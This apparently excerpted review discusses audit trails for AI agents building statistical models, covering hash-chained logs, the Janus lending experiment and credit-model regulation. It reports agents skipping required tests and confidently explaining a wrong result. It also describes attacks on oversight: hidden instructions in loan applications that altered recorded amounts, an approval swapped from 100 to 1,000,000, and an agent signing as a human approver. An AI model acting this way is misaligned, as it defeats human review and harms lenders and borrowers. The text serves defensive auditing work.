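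The agent wrote good plans but did not reliably follow them. In all six Chat and Code runs where it worked from its own plan, its code left the same 184 eyes out of one analysis by using a strict inequality at the group's boundary. The researchers' plan mostly prevented that error. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it in every run that used the prescribed data structure. Four of the eight completed runs still came close to the published main result, a hazard ratio of 1.434, while the other four reported ratios between 1.22 and 1.26.

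More autonomy did not prevent mistakes. One Cowork run produced nothing. In another, the agent divided the data into too many rows, which raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867. It also reversed the direction of an effect and confidently explained the reversal. The modes differ in their tools as well as their autonomy, and the study covers one older model and one dataset, so it does not show which mode is safest. Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert must read the model formula and the rules for including patients, since neither a good plan nor a plausible result proves that the code is right. They warn that this checking takes up much of the time the agent saves, and that novices can't do it.

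The agent in the study also skipped tests that nobody had waived. Its statistical method relies on an assumption about how risks change over time, and several variables in the data violated it. None of the original runs tested the assumption, and only one mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later told the agent to run the tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. The agent was able to run them, but the plan did not list them, so a controller had no missing stage to mark and an expert had no skip to approve or refuse.

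## What an audit trail must record and what it can prove

Wu and colleagues could tell that the agent had never tested its own assumption because they had its code and output. A reviewer who examines the loan model a year after the agent built it needs the same kind of evidence. An audit trail provides it: a time-ordered record of actions, checks and decisions from which a third party can reconstruct the work. For the loan model, it should contain:

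- the version of the plan in force at each moment
- the exact data and code, identified by fingerprints, and any random seeds
- every action and its output, including what the language model wrote
- the result of every check and the evidence that the check examined
- failed attempts and refused requests
- waivers and approvals, with the person who gave each one and what it covered

The log has to keep the language model's exact output because running the model again may give a different answer. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, sent 50 loan applications to a language model twice, with the same prompt and the same requested random seed, and one of the 50 outputs changed. Ahmadi Achachlouei distinguishes between replaying the log, recalculating the numbers and asking the agent again.

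The log should include failed attempts because the best-scoring of many models may just be the luckiest. If the log contains only the model the agent kept, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent tried one model or fifty. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose changes, and a coordinating program accepts or rejects them. The program writes exactly one log entry per decision and never deletes any. Each rejection is logged with the rule the proposal would have broken.

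A short log for the loan model could look like this:

| Time | Who or what | Event | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Controller | Opened the job under plan version 1 | Plan, fingerprint of the table of 20,000 loans |
| 09:05 | Agent | Defined default as 90 days without payment in the first two years | Saved definition |
| 09:10 | Loan analyst | Waived the missing-values part of the data check | Warehouse log, scope, expiry date |
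| 09:25 | Agent | Submitted a list of usable columns | First script, its output, the list |
| 09:26 | Gate | Rejected the list because it included the recovery payments | Check result |
| 09:40 | Agent | Submitted a shorter list, which the gate accepted | Second script, its output, the list, check result |
| 09:45 | Controller | Set 1,000 test loans apart | Seed, fingerprints of both sets |
| 11:30 | Agent | Fitted ten models and chose the seventh | Scripts, models, validation scores |
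| 11:35 | Lender's software | Assessed model 7, which got 801 of 1,000 test loans right | Model fingerprint, predictions |
| 11:36 | Controller | Refused to assess model 4 on the same loans | The agent's request, the reason |
| 14:00 | Reviewer | Approved version 1 of the report | Report, reviewer's signature |

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

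V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with the rules, r who was responsible and σ what protects the record. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | Question for the auditor | How the loan log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | It names a script but keeps neither the code nor the output |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | It shows the accepted list of columns but not the rejected one |
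| Policy checkability (ν) | Did the action comply? | It omits which loans each script read |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the analyst who granted the waiver |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can change an entry |

A log can look complete and still fail the first condition. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details recorded for each one. If the log includes every relevant script but keeps only two of the five details an auditor needs for each, the first score is 100% and the second is 40%.

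An unsolved problem with lifecycle coverage is that when the log has no entry for a missing-values check, the agent may have skipped the check, or the check may have run without being logged. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. A controller that opens and closes stages would produce these markers anyway.

Policy checkability has the most practical consequence for a lender. Checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. Nian and colleagues prove that the question always stays undecided if the rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry contains. Suppose the lender forbids scripts from reading the test loans before the final assessment. If the log never records which loans a script read, it can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. The lender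 therefore has to write its rules first and use them to decide what the log must record.

These conditions cover only rules that software can check, so they have the same limit as the programmed gates described earlier.

### The evidence behind the conditions

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, all made with tools that they developed themselves.

The first is a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records, but a project could fix all 617 and still keep no usable log. Their comparison of earlier research is more direct evidence about logs, since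 only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes.

The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A modelling job with 200 calls would take about two seconds longer, which is trivial. False alarms could be more of a nuisance. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would interrupt the same job two or three times.

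The third concerns missing logs. Nian and colleagues had agents write text with a hidden statistical pattern in its word choice, with a different secret key for each agent. When four to six agents worked together, an auditor who held the keys could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent from the final text alone. In a harsher test without any agent identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for rival methods.

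This would be of limited use to the lender, because the pattern could show which agent wrote a paragraph of the report but isn't present in a fitted model or an accuracy figure. Nian and colleagues add that recovery after the fact can neither check rules nor repair a record that somebody has altered. They have not yet audited a single system for all five conditions.

### A hash-chained log

The fifth condition comes in degrees. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

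- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without trace.
- Level 1: the system only adds entries, so nobody can delete or reorder them, but nothing ties the entries to each other.
- Level 2: each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, which makes a hash chain.
- Level 3: the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the system.

In a simplified chain, each entry's fingerprint, h, is the last four digits of (31 × the previous fingerprint) + x, where x is one number from the entry. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

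| Entry | x | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test loans set apart | 1,000 | 31 × 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 1000 |
| 2. Models fitted | 10 | 31 × 1,000 + 10 = 31,010 | 1010 |
| 3. Test loans predicted correctly | 801 | 31 × 1,010 + 801 = 32,111 | 2111 |
| 4. Report version approved | 1 | 31 × 2,111 + 1 = 65,442 | 5442 |

Suppose someone later changes 801 to 821 to make the model look better. The fingerprint of entry 3 becomes 2131, but entry 4 still contains 2111, so the mismatch reveals the edit.

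The forger could also recalculate the fingerprint of entry 4, getting 6062, and the chain would be consistent again. To catch this, the reviewer needs something the forger can't change. It could be a copy of the last fingerprint, 5442, stored elsewhere, or a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.

The simplified fingerprint is easy to defeat. For example, changing 801 to 10,801 leaves the last four digits unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which work on the full text of an entry and are designed so that finding a second text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

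### What an intact chain leaves open

A chain doesn't show that the log is complete. If somebody deletes entry 4, the remaining three entries form a valid chain that ends in 2111, and the log looks as if nobody had approved the report yet. Arslan's verification program had this weakness and accepted a signed log with its end cut off. It detected every attack in a simulated set because those attacks removed pieces only from the middle. The program now also checks a signed list of everything the log should contain.

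The person who holds the signing key can still write a second, consistent history and sign that. The usual remedy is to publish the latest fingerprint outside the system or have independent witnesses sign it. Arslan has designed such a feature but not built it. More simply, the lender could send the latest fingerprint to the reviewer every evening, so that the modelling team cannot rewrite earlier days unnoticed.

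The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent writes "data check complete" without checking the data, the chain preserves that false statement. The log should therefore contain receipts from the software that ran the code.

Finally, the work can be unsound even if every entry in the log is true. The log could accurately show that the agent kept the loan-length column, the gate accepted it and the reviewer signed the report. A later reviewer could at least find out how the mistake happened.

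### Evidence before effect

Many systems also write the log entry only after they act. If the program crashes between the two steps, or an attacker has taken control of the agent, the entry may be missing or wrong when it is most needed.

Arslan's system, Janus, records each proposed action, the decision on it and any answer from a person or a checking program in a signed, hash-chained log before the action can take effect. The decision rules use only the log, so an auditor with a copy of it and one public key can later recalculate every decision without running the language model.

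For the loan model, this rule would protect the single final assessment. The controller would record that the agent has used the test loans before releasing the score. If the controller crashed between these two steps, the log would show that the test loans had been used but would contain no score, and the lender might have to find new ones. If the controller released the score first, a crash could leave no record that the agent had seen it, so the agent could run a second assessment.

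Arslan tested the rule by killing the coordinating program at every step of 14 scenarios, 225 times in all. Each time, the resumed work reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. The verification program checked 100 million log entries in a little over four minutes.

### The lending test

Arslan also tried Janus on a simulated lending desk with a limit of 5,000 euros per loan. Of the 50 invented applications, 20 were ordinary, 12 asked for more than the limit, 10 contained hidden instructions to the language model, and 8 were malformed. One call to the model extracted the amount, and another recommended whether to approve the loan. Arslan compared Janus with a plain agent that received the same model outputs and paid whenever the model recommended approval. Under Janus, a small program also checked the amount against the limit.

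| Set-up | Over-limit loans approved | Paid by plain agent | Paid under Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit only in the software | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Same, but prompt no longer stated the currency unit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Every application approved, two sets of extracted amounts | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 | 0 |

The model stayed within the loan limit every time the prompt included it, even when an application contained hidden instructions. When the prompt omitted the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large, including three where the application made no attempt to trick it. For example, it described 15,000 euros for solar panels as reasonable.

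The zeros in the last column were expected because the checking program could not have let those loans through. Arslan notes that a plain agent with the same three-line check would also have refused them. The test is therefore good evidence for the value of a simple programmed limit but shows little about hash chains. Janus adds a way for an auditor to see what the model recommended, which figures the checking program received and why it refused.

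The test also produced untrue entries. In one application for 40,000 euros, a hidden instruction made the model record the amount as 4,000. Janus compares the recorded amount with the limit, not with the application, so its rules did not bar the payment. When Arslan replaced the model's recommendations with automatic approval, Janus paid four such loans using one set of extracted amounts and three using the other. The log of those payments was intact, and every decision in it was correct for the recorded amount.

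The experiment used one model and applications that Arslan wrote, so the six approvals can't be used to estimate how often models break such limits. It also relied on the agent's own program to obey a refusal. Janus has a stricter mode that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks refused actions, but Arslan did not use it in the tests with a real model.

### An approval for 100 that became 1,000,000

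While preparing this experiment, Arslan found a serious defect in Janus, which had passed all its own tests up to that point. An agent could ask for approval of a payment of 100, then change the amount to 1,000,000 before the person reviewing it had decided. When the person approved the 100, Janus applied the approval to the new amount, because it had tied the approval to the attempt rather than to the specific payment proposed.

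The audit found nothing wrong because it recalculated each decision from the facts in that decision's own entry, and each entry was correct by itself. An auditor had to compare the entries to see that the person had approved something else.

Arslan fixed the defect by freezing the proposal when the question was asked, then found four ways around the fix, and a review found a fifth. In a later outside review, an agent answered a question meant for a person by signing with its own key and claiming the person's role, and Janus accepted the answer. Because of another defect, the checking programs in the example application had received questions without any figures, so Arslan had written them to approve everything without checking anything.

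The table's fingerprint protects the loan analyst's waiver from the same failure, because the waiver no longer applies if the agent swaps the table. Ahmadi Achachlouei likewise wants each approval in bank validation to apply to only one version of the evidence.

### Snapshots and dataflows

A log of actions may not be enough to reconstruct the data. The lender's warehouse changes every day, so running an old script a year later would produce a different table. Some tools therefore store the data as well.

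DataRobot's *Data science agent*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes an agent that saves a snapshot each time one of its tools changes the data. Each snapshot has its own identifier, a link to the snapshots it came from, and the code that produced it. In the sample record, that code is a database query that adds a 25% tariff to import costs, so a reviewer can see this assumption in the record itself. The documentation lists an author and a creation time as mandatory, but the sample has neither, so a reviewer could tell what happened to the data but not who was responsible.

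*Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) presents a system that keeps steps and results together. The agent builds a dataflow, a diagram in which each box is an operation, such as filtering or joining tables, and each arrow shows where the data goes next. The system saves a version after every action, with a pointer from each box to its stored result. The analyst can open any earlier version, comment on it and have the agent continue from there on a new branch. The system keeps the old branch.

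In their example, an agent calculates the average rating of each film genre. The analyst notices that about 20% of the joined records have no rating and finds the box where the agent deletes them. She tells the agent to count them as zero instead, and the averages fall by 0.6. The record made the agent's choice easy to see and reverse, but it did not make her new choice a good one, because a missing rating does not mean that viewers rated the film zero.

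The dataflow also seems to help the agent. On KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 questions, an agent using GPT-5.2 got 79.1% right with BobFlow at 8.4 cents per question, compared with 68.3% at 9.6 cents with ordinary scripts. Bai and colleagues did not measure whether the dataflow helps reviewers find more mistakes.

Keeping everything creates privacy problems when the data is personal. Ten snapshots of the loan table contain ten copies of 20,000 people's financial data, and a log that nobody can change conflicts with a borrower's right to have data erased. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't resolve it. Janus encrypts personal details and can destroy the key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

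### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12(1), as Arslan quotes it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This duty will not apply to credit-assessment systems until 2 December 2027, the date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act after delays in the technical standards. A private lender's system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

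The consumer-loan model would therefore need automatic logs if the lender introduced it in the EU after that date. A model that scores only companies would not fall into this category. The duty applies to the system that assesses borrowers, not to the agent that built it. Article 12(1) therefore covers a log of the scores that the finished model gives to applicants more clearly than a log of how the agent chose the model. The Act has separate documentation duties, which the amendments simplify for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

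EU rules on the financial sector's computer systems also apply to the log itself. Arslan quotes their requirement for protection "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access", and a database that anyone on the modelling team can edit would be unlikely to meet it.

### Guidance

American bank regulators, by contrast, have issued guidance that sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve released its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, with two other regulators on 17 April 2026. It replaces all of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, although Ahmadi Achachlouei says it replaces most of it. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

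A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly, but keeps conventional statistical models and other non-generative AI in scope. If a bank's agent fits a logistic regression that predicts loan default, the guidance covers the regression but not the agent. The bank has to decide for itself how to control the agent and what to log. The exclusion may not be permanent, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its notice of the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

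For the loan model itself, the guidance recommends much of what the six stages produce: a clear statement of purpose, an assessment of data quality, tests on data not used to develop the model, and documentation that helps the bank track exceptions. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need prevents that, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. This arrangement is much like the waiver for a postponed final assessment.

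In medicine, the main guidance on reporting is *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and they cover what researchers publish, whatever method or tool they used. It defines test data by the same rule as the loan example, with patients in place of loans. One item covers whether the code is available. Another group is developing a more detailed guideline on code, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026).

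Researchers often leave out what such checklists ask for. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) reviewed 53 studies. Those that used machine learning reported on average 28% of what TRIPOD+AI recommends, while those that used conventional statistics reported 38% of the older TRIPOD checklist. The two figures come from different checklists, and many of the studies probably appeared before TRIPOD+AI existed, so the figures are better evidence of researchers' reporting habits than of their willingness to follow the new guidance.

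*Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) proposes seven steps for putting these recommendations into daily practice when a research team uses language models. The steps run from defining which tasks the model may do to protecting patients' data. The fourth step is the audit trail, in which the team records the model's provider and version, where it runs, all prompts and settings, the sources it retrieved and each version of its output. At the fifth step, the quality gates, experts must sign off on the selection of literature, the extraction of data, the statistics and the references.

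Users of Frutuoso's checklists mark each item yes, no or "not applicable", such as whether a named person is responsible for the statistics or a second person has checked important results. The checklists make items hard to forget, but they mostly record that a document or signature exists. An expert who signs off the statistics after reading only the report leaves the same entry as one who has read the code. The sign-off would be more informative if the expert also had to record which scripts and results they had examined, with a hash of each version.
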